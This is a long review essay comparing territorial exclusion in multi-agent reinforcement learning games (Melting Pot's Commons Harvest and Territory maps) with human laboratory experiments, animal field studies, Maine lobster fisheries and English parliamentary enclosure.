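An agent that holds the only entrance to a room can nearly eliminate the risk from rivals. It then faces the same problem as an agent alone in an orchard, which learners can solve. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes this as turning one hard group problem into a set of separate, easier single-agent problems. According to Leibo and colleagues, agents first learn to zap invaders in the corridor, and they benefit from leaving apples uneaten only after that.

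On the Partnership map, each guard depends on the other to hold its own entrance and to leave enough apples, so the map does not reduce to single-agent problems in this way. A greedy partner threatens the patch as much as an intruder does.

A hit also achieves less than it did in 2017. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) gives a time-out of 25 steps for the Open map, much longer than the 4 frames in the rebuilt version's documentation. Even so, an empty spot in a dense patch has only about a 47% chance of refilling before the rival returns, roughly half the chance in the 2017 game. On the Partnership map, however, walls add to the delay, because an agent returning from a time-out always reappears outside the room and has to get past a guarded entrance again.

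### Selfish agents with a door to guard

Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three learning methods, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, for a billion steps each. They trained one version of each group on the agents' own rewards and another on rewards shared across the group. The scores below are apples per agent when each group played with its own members, listed in the order A3C, OPRE, V-MPO.

| Map | Own rewards | Shared rewards | Random actions |
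|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1, 16.2, 16.3 | 51.2, 64.0, 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 50.6, 52.9, 99.4 | 16.8, 27.6, 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19.5, 19.0, 21.1 | 20.1, 39.5, 45.3 | 0.2 |

On the Open map, agents trained selfishly for a billion steps ended up with about half as many apples as agents acting at random. On the Closed map, selfish agents did better than agents with shared rewards under all three methods. On the Partnership map, agents with shared rewards did better again, though only barely for A3C.

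This pattern fits the explanation that selfish agents avoid much of their problem when one agent can guard a room, but not when guarding it takes two. The results also include harvest figures, which were missing for the 2017 walled maps.

Each score comes from a single training run, and the maps differ in layout as well as in how easy they are to guard, so the ranking of selfish and sharing agents on the same map is more reliable evidence than the jump from 16 to 99 between maps. Shared rewards can also make learning harder, since an agent cannot easily tell which of its actions helped. *Melting Pot 2.0*, which used three runs per method, again lists Open and Partnership among the worlds where sharing agents did best, but not Closed.

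Another 2021 result suggests that agents on the Closed map had learned different roles. When every player was a copy of one selfish agent, the average score fell by 21% for V-MPO and by about 43% for the other two methods. The score did not fall on the Open map. Probably only some members of each group had become good at holding rooms, so copies of a poor guard did badly together.

Early possession may also stop others from learning. One Closed test puts four focal players among twelve bots that zap and guard rooms. A3C agents that had trained with one another averaged 44 apples. A3C agents that trained from the start in the test itself, against the same bots, averaged 0, as did agents acting at random. They probably got into a room too rarely to learn what to do inside. The bots already had experience when the newcomers began, much like the early leader that no other agent caught up with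 on the uneven 2017 map.

A similar test on the Partnership map, with four newcomers among twelve aggressive bots, had the opposite result. Agents that trained in this test averaged 224 apples, while A3C agents that had trained with one another averaged 72. The designers had expected the newcomers to have little chance of forming a partnership and holding a room. The two tests used different bots, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that established agents can shut out learners more easily when there is one door to guard.

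### Walls that pay rent

In the Territory games, players earn reward from walls instead of apples. A player claims a wall by painting it its own colour, either by touching it or by shooting paint at it from up to 2 squares away. If the wall gets no new paint for 25 steps, it dries and starts giving its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. A player that paints ten walls by step 75 of a 1,000-step episode and keeps them starts earning reward at step 100 and collects about 10 × 0.01 × 900 = 90 by the end.

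In Territory, a claimed wall gives reward at the same rate however long it has been claimed, and players gain nothing by leaving walls unclaimed. Because players cannot overuse the resource, Territory can help explain how agents claim, fight over, and divide land, but not whether dividing land protects a resource that grows there.

Only fighting destroys walls. Two hits from the beam remove a wall permanently. Losing a wall at step 100 means losing about 9 in future reward. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed again. Fights are therefore much riskier than in Commons Harvest, where the loser soon returns.

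In Territory: Rooms, players start in separate rooms, which are an obvious way to divide the map, but they can break through the walls and invade. Suppose two neighbours have ten dry walls each, and one considers destroying one of the other's walls, removing the neighbour and painting the nine that remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker's own walls are worth 10 and the captured ones 9, but the captured walls give reward only after the new paint dries, which cuts their value to about 7. If an attacker that loses the fight loses everything, attacking is worthwhile only when its chance of winning exceeds 10/17, or about 59%.

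Equally matched neighbours should therefore leave each other alone, at least in this simple case. In the 2021 version, paint took 100 steps to dry and start producing reward, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 75%. The length of the drying delay can thus determine how much neighbours fight.

*Melting Pot 2.0* describes how an invasion spreads. A player that invades leaves its own room undefended, so a neighbour gains by moving in without a fight, leaving its own room open to others. Each break-in also destroys walls that could have given a player reward.

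One test for this kind of instability adds a bot that does nothing. The other players can easily remove it and share its land, but whoever takes over its room may then hold more land than it can defend, which could tempt others to attack.

Scores from 2021 suggest that peaceful division depended on familiar neighbours. A3C agents in Territory: Rooms averaged 236 when playing with their own group, equivalent to each holding about 26 walls for 900 steps. When one aggressive bot joined the group, the other eight averaged 186. A single A3C agent among eight aggressive bots averaged 27. An agent trained among those bots averaged 273, so agents could do well there, but those trained with peaceful neighbours had not learned how.

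Peace also depended on the learning method. V-MPO agents averaged 54 with their own group and 128 when an aggressive bot replaced one of them. Leibo and colleagues do not explain this result, but the V-MPO agents may have harmed one another more than the bot did.

*Melting Pot 2.0* adds a third map, Territory: Inside Out, where five players start around a maze of walls that changes each episode. The players therefore have to settle their borders again every episode and cannot learn one fixed set.

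### Behaviour that the designers put in

Some of the bots fight or respect boundaries because DeepMind designed their training to produce that behaviour. On the Open map, one set of bots is quick to zap because it trained alongside bots that received extra reward for zapping. Another set never zaps because it received a penalty whenever it used the beam in training. The aggressive Territory bots received no extra reward for zapping but trained alongside bots that did.

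The strongest intervention is on the Partnership map. Leibo and colleagues wanted to test whether agents could trust a partner, but knew from earlier work that agents rarely learned to do so. They therefore penalized their bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, guard the entrance there and pick only that side's apples, which made its half of the shared room much like a private one.

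Such a bot is a reliable partner, and the penalty no longer applies during tests. But its respect for the line does not show that learners develop boundaries by themselves. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the bots do not understand trust in any general way. They also selected the bots, checking candidates over 10 to 30 episodes and rejecting any that did not behave as intended.

In the 2022 tests, starting positions also determine who holds the land first. In the Closed tests, two players start inside the rooms and the others start outside. In the Partnership tests, two players start inside the room together. In the 2021 description of Partnership, agents instead race for the rooms, and those "lucky enough" to arrive first succeed. A player that starts inside has to learn to keep a room but not to win one, so the 2022 tests show more about defence than about how territories arise.

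### The same score for different divisions

If two of seven focal players hold the rooms and collect 175 apples each while the other five get nothing, the average is 50 apples and equality is 2/7, or about 0.29. If all seven took turns in the rooms and collected 50 each, equality would be 1, but the average, and so the Melting Pot score, would be the same.

*Melting Pot 2.0* acknowledges that turn-taking could in principle produce as large a harvest as exclusion with much less inequality, but notes that it would take considerable trust and that the designers had never seen agents learn it spontaneously. That is useful evidence about the learning methods they tried, but it does not show that turn-taking is impossible. Researchers who choose methods by their Melting Pot scores have no reason to look for it.

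Tests with few focal players favour exclusion more directly. In one, two focal players start inside the rooms and have to keep out bots that overharvest. The bots' returns do not count towards the score, so if the focal players collect 175 each, the score is 175 even if the bots outside get nothing.

The Territory score also doesn't distinguish a peaceful division of the walls from a conquest. If nine players hold ten walls each for 900 steps, they average 90. If one player removes the other eight early on and holds all ninety walls for just as long, it collects 810 and the average is again 90. A high score therefore shows only that somebody held the walls and that few were destroyed.

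Leibo and colleagues proposed an optional measure of equality, based on the Gini coefficient. It treats negative returns as zero, which avoids the below-zero scores that fines can cause. But it covers only the bots, so it cannot show how the tested agents divide what they get. The paper gives the measure's lowest value as 0, although the formula's minimum is one divided by the number of bots.

Later work still mostly reports averages. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of entries to a Melting Pot contest, reports scores relative to the 2022 baselines, so a score above 1 beats the best of them. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) follows the contest's procedure on the Open map. It takes the best agent from ten training runs, places five copies of it with two exploitative bots and averages the results over 100 tests. This shows what a method can achieve, but not how often its other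 training runs ended in depletion.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt all three Commons Harvest maps in faster software. They trained agents with PPO and varied the weight that each agent's reward gave to apples eaten by others. At a weight of 0.25, an agent gains a quarter as much from an apple another agent eats as from one it eats itself. At a weight of 1, all agents have the same reward.

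| Weight on others' apples | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

The first row conflicts with the 2021 results. Selfish agents did hardly any better with rooms to guard than without, and on each of the three maps fewer than two apples remained on average. With fully shared rewards, about 18 to 24 remained. Sharing also raised the Closed score almost fivefold, whereas in 2021 sharing lowered it.

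The learning method may partly explain the conflicting results, since Caftory and colleagues also found that selfish PPO agents collapsed and never recovered. The agents in Guo and colleagues' main training curves share a single network, which makes it harder for one to become a skilled guard before the rest. The new maps are also not exact copies of the originals. Whatever the cause, a room with one entrance is evidently not enough to make selfish learners conserve apples.

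Rooms helped agents that cared a little about others. At a weight of 0.25, the Closed score rose from 71 to 191, while the Open score barely changed. Rooms may reduce the concern for others that agents need before restraint becomes worthwhile. At a weight of 1, the Open map had the highest score, so walls offered no advantage to agents whose interests already matched.

It is less clear that any agent was guarding the rooms. Guo and colleagues put selfish agents into groups that had trained on shared rewards. On the Open map, one selfish agent did severe damage because it ate the last apples in patches the others had left to regrow. On the Closed map, that took more than one selfish agent. Their explanation does not depend on guarding. After stripping one room, a lone selfish agent has to find the entrance to the other and walk there.

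On this account, walls protect apples by slowing the damage, even if no agent fires a beam. The same effect could have contributed to the 2021 scores on the Closed map. Neither study reports runs with the beam disabled, which would separate the effect of the walls from the effect of guards.

Other recent scores on these maps remain low. In a paper collected in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Vargas, Kastel and colleagues gave agents a second network that evaluates the first one's performance. On the Closed map, the average reward rose from 18.9 to 20.6, still below the 32.8 of the best baseline from 2022. On Territory: Inside Out, it rose from 63.5 to 76.5, below a baseline of 80.3. These agents trained for only 1.5 million steps, compared with a billion for the baseline, so the shortfall may reflect training time more than the method.

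In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent a goal that it either meets or fails to meet over an episode, such as reaching a target without any collisions. They measure how often agents meet their goals and also estimate exploitability, which average scores leave out. Exploitability is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

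In the Territory games, exploitability would also show whether a division of land is stable. If each agent earns 90 by holding ten walls but could earn 120 through the best invasion, exploitability is at least 30, even if no agent has yet learned to invade. A group with a high average score could therefore start fighting once one agent discovers how to invade.

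## Laboratory experiments with people

The commons game closely resembles a computer game that people had already played for money. In that game, five participants steer figures around a shared grid and collect green tokens, which grow back only next to other tokens. Participants cannot remove a rival from play, but depending on the version, they can talk, fine one another or vote to divide the grid into private plots.

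### Borders that began in conversation

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) had participants play three rounds with the grid open to everyone. The title refers to territorial use rights in fisheries, which put particular fishers or communities in charge of particular areas. Participants stripped the grid quickly in round after round when they could not communicate, but when they could talk face to face, they agreed on informal ways to divide the space and slow the harvest.

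Some participants had taken part in an earlier experiment that used private plots to control harvesting. Their rules were more effective than those of newcomers, but imitated the plots they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use, and they invented a variety of new rules. Dividing the space was therefore one of several solutions, and it probably appealed to participants partly because of their earlier experience.

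Perolat and colleagues cite this study as a case of territories emerging "spontaneously" in the laboratory. The word is fair in that the experimenters imposed no borders. But the participants discussed their borders first, which the 2017 agents could not do, and when the participants could not talk, they depleted the grid.

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) compared talk with fines. The 165 participants played in 33 groups of five and earned 2 cents per token. Each group played six four-minute periods, three with neither talk nor fines and three with one or both. Participants talked by text message before a period began. During a period with fines, anyone could pay one token to take two from someone else.

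The grid started with 210 tokens, and a group that harvested carefully could collect about 665 per period. Groups that at first could neither talk nor impose fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and they got faster with practice. Groups harvested more when they could talk, and those that could talk from the start showed no significant drop in harvest after they lost that ability. When groups became able to impose fines but still could not talk, their harvest fell, even before fees and fines were subtracted.

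Participants who could not talk often held back from fining because they feared retaliation. Those who could talk mainly fined people for breaking an agreement. Without an agreement, the target of a fine may not know what to do differently. The fine was also mild, taking only twice what the person imposing it paid. In the version of Harvest where one envious agent was enough to protect the apples, a hit took 50 times as much reward from the target as the shooter gave up.

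### Private plots with everyone still harvesting

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues let some groups choose between open access and private plots. They recruited 165 undergraduates at Indiana University, again in groups of five, and paid them 1 cent per token. The grid had 1,000 cells, half of which held tokens at the start. An empty cell's chance of refilling was proportional to the share of its neighbours that held tokens, so tokens grew back fastest when the grid was about half full.

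Every group began with a round open to all members. Before the second round, the researchers imposed plots on nine groups and let 20 others vote on whether to have them. A vote in favour cost 50 tokens, more than a quarter of what the average participant had earned in the first round, and the plots took effect only if at least three of a group's five members paid. Of the 100 people with a vote, 46 paid, and nine of the 20 groups got plots. The third round was open to all members again.

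Each plot covered 200 cells. Owners could not keep anyone out, but the computer had a 10% chance of catching a trespasser for each token taken. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 each time after that. Until the first catch, a stolen token was worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 tokens on average. After one catch the expected gain was zero, and after two the trespasser lost an average of 0.5 tokens for each one taken.

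| | Round 1, open | Round 2, plots | Round 3, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per person, plots chosen | 178 | 278 | 200 |
| Tokens per person, plots imposed | 173 | 289 | 187 |
| Seconds until the last token, plots chosen | 81 | 290 | 138 |
| Seconds until the last token, plots imposed | 76 | 319 | 93 |

In the 11 groups where the vote failed, participants collected 178 tokens each in round 2 and the grid lasted 86 seconds. Plots made the resource last more than three times as long and raised the harvest by more than half, whether or not participants had chosen them.

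All five people could harvest throughout, so a drop in the number of active harvesters cannot explain the improvement, although it might explain the recovery in the 2017 training runs. For people, at least, exclusive use can preserve a depletable resource without reducing that number. But the owners had a great advantage over an armed agent because the computer guarded their plots for them.

Even with their own plots, people on average collected far less than they could have. An owner who kept a plot half full could have collected about 660 tokens in round 2, more than twice the average.

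Participants took about 16 tokens each from other people's plots, mostly from cells near the border. They took more when a neighbour's plot was fuller than their own, and they did not particularly target people who had stolen from them. This supports the suspicion that a well-kept patch attracts raiders. About 30% of participants never stole, although the first thefts were profitable on average. Another 20 people kept stealing until the computer had caught them at least three times, at which point each theft lost them money. Expected fines therefore explain only some of the behaviour.

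### Inequality after the borders came down

In the groups that chose plots, people who had paid for them collected 129 more tokens in round 2 than in round 1, and those who had not paid collected 34 more. Neither payers nor non-payers lost on average, unlike the former users in Weitzman's model. Everyone in these groups received a plot of the same size, whereas the walled maps of 2017 had four regions for twelve agents.

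Inequality rose measurably only in round 3, when the plots were gone. The average share was 0.2, and the spread of shares within a group was 0.057, up from 0.036 in round 1. If these figures are standard deviations and the shares were evenly spaced, equality on the 2017 metric fell from about 0.9 to about 0.85. People who had voted for plots kept harvesting slowly on the open grid, and those who had voted against plots took much of what the slow harvesters left.

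Janssen and colleagues describe the higher earnings in round 3 as coming "at a cost of more inequality". The added inequality came from people free riding on others' restraint after exclusion had ended, so it differs from the trade-off often attributed to exclusion itself.

In round 1, before participants knew about plots, groups with more unequal shares collected more tokens. Inequality accounted for about half of the variation in harvests between groups. Some participants moved slowly and left tokens that could seed new ones, which faster participants then collected. A larger harvest and greater inequality can therefore occur together without exclusion, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting simulations that show both.

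### Fights over patchy food

People in the token experiments could not fight for a place. For *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built a virtual world where ten participants could forage and fight for food items that they later exchanged for cash. Food was spread evenly in one condition and grew in patches in the other. Participants could not discuss the situation, and when two of them wanted the same item, their avatars could only inflict damage, smile or leave (Wilson, 2015, *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*).

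In the patchy world, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. In the even world, serious fights were rare and arriving first brought no such advantage. DeScioli and Wilson call this pattern an ownership convention, a shared practice that settles who gets a resource without a serious fight. It appeared without talk or outside enforcement, but only in the patchy world, where there was something worth fighting over.

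Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the kind of territory that agents might learn. However, a record of who won does not by itself show why the latecomers lost. They may have respected the earlier arrival's claim, or arriving first may have given a practical advantage in a fight.

Learning agents could help separate these explanations. The 2017 agents have no memory, so they have no record of who reached a patch first. If they played the patchy game and the earlier arrival still usually won, position alone could produce the pattern. If the earlier arrival did not usually win, the human result would look more like a convention.

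### The price of entering a fight

In the commons game, an agent can start a fight almost for free. Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, studied what happens when starting one is expensive. In their model, rivals compete for resources at many locations. Each rival's share of a location equals its share of the total effort there, and effort costs more the further the location is from the rival's base. Rival $i$'s profit at one location is

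$$\Pi_i = Y\,\frac{e_i}{e_i+e_j} - c_i e_i - K$$

Here $Y$ is the value of the resource, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two rivals' efforts, $c_i$ is the cost of each unit of effort and $K$ is the fixed cost of joining the fight. If both join and choose their best efforts, this works out at

$$\Pi_i = Y\left(\frac{c_j}{c_i+c_j}\right)^2 - K$$

Suppose a location is worth 90, and each unit of effort costs the nearer rival 1 and the more distant rival 2. If both fight for it, the nearer rival earns 40 and the distant one earns 10, before subtracting a fixed cost of joining. If that cost is 5, both profit and the location stays contested. If it is 20, the distant rival would lose 10 by joining, while the nearer one would still make 20. The distant rival therefore has reason to stay out, which leaves the nearer one with exclusive control.

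In the laboratory, higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, and the typical participant behaved much as the model predicts. The pattern also held in the half of the sessions where Adamson and Kimbrough did not tell participants how effort affected their chances. People can evidently learn some territorial behaviour from its results, without a full explanation of the game.

Adamson and Wilson (2024), in *Territory in the state of nature*, varied how unevenly resources were distributed and whether rivals were equally strong. When resources were evenly distributed, equally strong participants chose ranges that were more exclusive and overlapped less than the model predicted. When resources were unevenly distributed, rivals' ranges engulfed those of weaker participants more often than predicted. Equal strength therefore favoured separate territories among people. On the large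 open map of 2017, by contrast, the only reported territory belonged to the only agent with a beam.

### Possessions that anyone could take

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) asked whether people would respect one another's possessions when nothing stopped them from taking things. Each of eight participants controlled a field that produced red and blue items and a house that turned items into cash. Working alone, a participant could earn 30 or 26 cents per period, depending on type. Two participants of different types who specialised and traded could earn 90 and 80 cents.

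Participants could drag items out of anyone's field or house at no cost, but they had to discover this themselves because it wasn't in the instructions. They could chat throughout the 67-minute session. They started in pairs, the pairs merged into groups of four without warning, and the fours later merged into a group of eight.

Some groups came to respect possessions and others did not. Success depended on members organising themselves, seeing what they could gain from trade, persuading one another to stop taking things and then keeping to that agreement. In further treatments, Kimbrough and colleagues gave participants the option of protecting their own possessions, which on average tended to make outcomes worse. Better defences do not necessarily help a group, just as the orchard yielded most when some agents had no beam.

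Participants already had an idea of theft when they entered the experiments. Wilson counted words in the chats from four related experiments with 480 participants. Forms of "steal" appeared 397 times in 175,143 words, about 50 times the rate in a large sample of American English, although the instructions used neutral language. In another experiment, people could copy a good without depriving its maker of it. They never used the word in 5,183 words of chat, compared with about twelve uses expected at the earlier rate. Participants seem to have applied the idea only to taking that leaves someone else with less.

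The software also assigned each participant a house and a field, which gave them a strong hint from the start. Wilson accepts that people bring experience of secure property into the laboratory and does not claim to have recreated the origin of property.

*The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment about whaling in which participants hunted moving circles that anyone could take. If two people caught the same circle, each received only a quarter of its value, so half was wasted. Civil-minded groups readily agreed to leave a circle alone while someone else's line held it. They did not reliably adopt a rule that gave a circle to whoever had marked it first, even when the prey was fast and hard to catch. Claims to something not yet in hand were harder to establish, and an agent that leaves apples on a tree for later would need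 others to respect such a claim.

### People and learners side by side

Kimbrough's *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2011) put software agents and people in the same economy of fields and houses. These simple learning agents returned favours and made small changes that raised their earnings. Kimbrough had tuned them to match human behaviour under protected property, but their behaviour differed from people's once theft was possible. In five of six sessions, people invented "mutual taking", in which partners traded by taking agreed goods from each other. The agents had not come up with this themselves, but when Kimbrough gave them the option, they adopted it and matched human behaviour again.

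Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without bargaining or other advanced reasoning. The human experiments do not rule this out, but they offer little support for it in people. Groups that had only open access and did not talk were still stripping the grid in their third round. The groups that did better had talked or had experience with plots.

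However, the people had far less practice than the agents. The orchard began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, and people would need 100 hours to play 1,500 four-minute rounds. But people depleted the grid in their first paid round, after one minute of practice, while the agents took about 900 episodes to learn to harvest fast enough to cause a collapse. People might also find some form of exclusion after many hours of silent play.

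People can change how they treat rivals over the course of a session. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let participants give resources, take them or resist a taker at a loss to both sides. Many started by taking and later shifted to giving in return for gifts, although the instructions did not suggest it. By contrast, the 2017 agents, which had no way to give one another apples, tagged more as they gained experience during their recovery.

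Several differences prevent a direct comparison between the 2017 agents and the people who had private plots:

| | Commons game | Token grid with plots |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 12 | 5 |
| View | part of the map | whole grid |
| What keeps others out | an agent's own beam | fines from the computer |
| Cost of exclusion to the holder | time spent chasing and aiming | none during the round |
| Rivals' ability to harvest | lost for 25 steps after a hit | never interrupted |
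| Experience | thousands of episodes | one practice round and three paid rounds |

A closer comparison would give people the time-out beam but no chat. Researchers could run it on an open map and on one with single entrances. People would also need to play many sessions, since a short experiment might show only the collapse.

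## Field studies of animals, fishers and enclosed land

In the laboratory, a computer guarded people's private plots. Birds, limpets and lobster fishers must guard their own territories, using time and energy they could have put into finding food or earning a living. Field studies can therefore show when exclusion is worth the time and energy outside a simulation. They are less useful for showing whether exclusion conserves a resource, because territories are not assigned at random.

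### When an area is worth defending

The standard explanation in biology of when animals defend territory comes from Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*. He argued that animals evolve to fight over an area when they compete there for something scarce and when an individual gains more from defending the area than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and injuries. He called an area economically defendable when the gains from defending it exceed these losses.

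Brandt's cormorants nest on cliffs and feed at sea. They cannot keep rivals away from moving fish, so however scarce food becomes, each bird defends only its nest and a few feet of bare ground around it. A male sage grouse could in principle guard a feeding area, but food is so plentiful in the breeding season that guarding it would be wasted effort. Males instead fight over places to display to females.

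The denser the food, the shorter the boundary an animal must defend to get the same amount. Suppose an animal needs 100 units of food and each square metre provides one. It can live on a plot 10 metres by 10, with a boundary of 40 metres. If each square metre provides only a quarter of a unit, it needs a plot 20 metres by 20, and the boundary doubles to 80 metres. Predictability matters too, because an animal gains nothing by defending a place where no food appears.

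Rufous hummingbirds defend patches of flowers during their migration through Arizona. Their territories vary a hundredfold in area but only fivefold in number of flowers, much as Umbeck's theory predicts for gold claims.

Brown also rejected the idea that territorial behaviour evolved because it stops populations from outgrowing their food. If a territorial bird's restraint benefited every bird in the population equally, the genes behind it would not become more common. Defending a territory has to benefit the individual that does it, and any limit on the population is a by-product, as the orchard's recovery may have been.

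Even as a by-product, exclusion can keep many birds from breeding. Brown cites studies in which researchers removed the breeding birds from an area and others quickly moved in, which strongly suggests that the residents had been keeping them from breeding. Five years later, when Brown reviewed the evidence in *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds*, researchers still disagreed about how often this limits whole populations.

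Dyson-Hudson and Smith (1978), in *Human Territoriality*, applied the same reasoning to people and predicted territories where resources are dense and predictable. But Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, found that among four Bushman groups in southern Africa, the most territorial ones lived where resources were sparsest and most variable.

Her explanation is that people can defend land without patrolling its edge, by requiring visitors to ask permission and controlling who joins the group that uses the land. Checking who belongs takes little more effort for a large area than for a small one, so sparse land can be worth defending. The 2017 agents could not defend land this way because they could not tell one rival from another.

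*An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) tested defensibility against a rival theory in a large ethnographic database. Foragers invested more in territory where population was denser, fishing provided more of the diet and warfare was more common. Both theories predict all three patterns, so these results do not favor either.

### A limpet's patch of algae

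The owl limpet, a large snail-like animal on the Pacific coast of North America, holds territory without rules or talk. Stimson (1970), in *Territorial Behavior of the Owl Limpet*, described how each large limpet lives on about 1,000 square centimetres of rock and grazes the film of algae that covers it. It shoves other limpets off the patch with its shell.

When Stimson removed owl limpets, smaller limpets moved in and soon grazed down the algal film. This closely matches one prediction for the orchard, that rivals will strip a guarded patch once the guard can no longer keep them out. The decline is also evidence against thinning as the explanation, because removing a large grazer should have helped the algae if only the number of grazers mattered.

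The experiment is stronger than most field evidence because Stimson changed who held the patch and observed the result. But the limpets that moved in were other, smaller species, so the study cannot show how exclusion divides a harvest among similar competitors. A healthy algal film on one patch also doesn't show that the whole rock holds more algae, since the limpets pushed off it keep grazing elsewhere.

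### Lobster grounds held by groups

Lobster territories on the coast of Maine belong to groups, whereas in most of the simulations a territory belongs to one agent. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how the Maine territories have changed, reports that to start fishing, a newcomer needs a state licence and must also be accepted by the "gang" that fishes from a particular harbour. He may then set traps only in that gang's traditional area. If someone keeps crossing the boundary, people secretly destroy his gear. The state does not recognise these territories.

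In the 1970s the anthropologist James Acheson compared two kinds of lobster-fishing territory. In one, a gang of fishers controls the water near its harbour firmly, but its control weakens with distance, so boats from several harbours mix at the edges. In the other, the gang defends a sharp boundary around the whole territory. Acheson found that fishers in the strictly defended areas caught more lobsters per trap, caught larger ones and earned more.

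One would expect these results if exclusion protected lobsters, but the strictly defended areas lay mostly around islands, where the sea bed and the lobsters may have differed anyway. Fishers in some of these areas had also agreed to limit their traps or stop fishing for part of the year. Exclusion may have made those agreements worthwhile, since outsiders could not take the lobsters that members left, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of excluding outsiders from that of the agreements.

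Displaced boats are also a problem, as displaced pickers are in the orchard. If one gang turns fishers away and they set their traps in loosely defended areas, the two kinds of territory could differ widely even though the coast as a whole had no more lobsters than before.

The state's total catch is also a poor test. It passed 30 million pounds a year after 1989 and kept rising, but warming in the Gulf of Maine and the state's long-standing ban on landing very small and very large lobsters could have contributed to the increase.

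Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, explain the boundaries as the result of rival groups deciding whether to defend their own ground or push into someone else's. On this account, a boundary can last without an agreement if neither side expects to gain by moving it. A similar standoff occurs between equally matched neighbours in DeepMind's Territory games.

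Lobster fishers in north-east England also form territories. Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Territoriality as a Driver of Fishers' Spatial Behavior in the Northumberland Lobster Fishery*, found that informal claims helped determine where people fished. The study examined where fishers placed their gear, so it does not show whether the territories protect lobsters.

Group members who keep outsiders away still share a common-pool resource with one another, but the boundary can help by leaving each member with fewer rivals. Suppose each rival would strip the five-site apple patch about once every 250 steps. With eleven rivals, the chance that somebody strips it is about 4.3% per step, well above the 2.4% at which an agent does better to eat the last three apples itself. If five agents hold the patch together and keep the other seven out, each member has only four rivals. The chance falls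 to about 1.6%, and restraint becomes the better choice.

Defending the boundary is itself a shared task, though. A lobsterman who cuts an intruder's gear risks retaliation or prosecution, while everyone in his gang benefits. Agents face a small version of this problem on the Melting Pot map where it takes two to guard a room, and selfish learners did poorly there in 2021.

Reindeer herding in Norway offers some evidence on group size. Hausner, Fauchald and Jernsletten (2012), in *Community-Based Management*, studied Sámi herders, who work in cooperative groups called siidas. By the study's measures of sustainability, small winter pastures shared by few siidas were in better condition than large ones. Groups whose membership stayed stable through the year also did better.

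Groups whose herders were more equal also had healthier pastures, the opposite of what one would expect if sustainability required giving up equality. The finding is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. Equal herders may find it easier to agree on limits, or a healthy pasture may keep the poorest herders from falling behind. Under either explanation, a bounded group had both equality and sustainability.

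### Enclosure by act of Parliament

English enclosure excluded people from land by law. Before enclosure, farmers in much of the country owned scattered strips in large open fields, and villagers had customary rights to graze animals, cut turf or gather fuel on shared land. An act of enclosure ended those rights and regrouped the strips into compact private farms. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, studied the acts passed between 1750 and 1830.

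A simple comparison of enclosed and unenclosed parishes would mislead. Enclosure was expensive, and parishes that had already fenced much of their land by private agreement had the least to gain from an act. They would count as unenclosed although they already had many of the benefits of enclosure.

Heldring and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in how Parliament treated petitions. A committee made up mainly of local members checked each bill against a long list of legal requirements, and about a fifth of the bills failed. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes that succeeded. A high share suggests that the parish would have faced a lenient committee. If leniency was unrelated to the quality of local farming, any link between leniency and later harvests should reflect enclosure.

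They checked this assumption as far as the records allow. The success rate of nearby petitions was unrelated to a parish's wealth in 1525, its suitability for wheat or the presence of nobles and members of Parliament in 1700. The result for wheat changed little when they left out up to about 100 of the nearest parishes, but the estimate fell towards zero when they left out more.

Heldring and colleagues estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%, with a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 82%. The estimate applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. These parishes probably had more to gain than most. The estimate for the average parish is 75% to 78% lower, a gain of about 10%.

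| Evidence | Estimated effect of enclosure |
|---|---|
| Wheat yields, parishes swayed by their chances in Parliament | 45% higher |
| Wheat yields, average parish | about 10% higher |
| Rents on charity-owned plots, before and after | about 25% higher |
| Productivity implied by those rents | about 7.5% higher |
| Wheat yields in Robert Allen's 1992 comparison of parishes | 1.9% higher |

It is therefore more certain that yields rose than by how much. A larger wheat harvest does not show that the soil was conserved, since a farmer can raise yields for a while by exhausting it. The most relevant evidence is that enclosed parishes grew more turnips and more often used a four-course crop rotation, both of which help to restore soil. The owner of a compact farm could make such changes without the coordination among villagers that open fields required.

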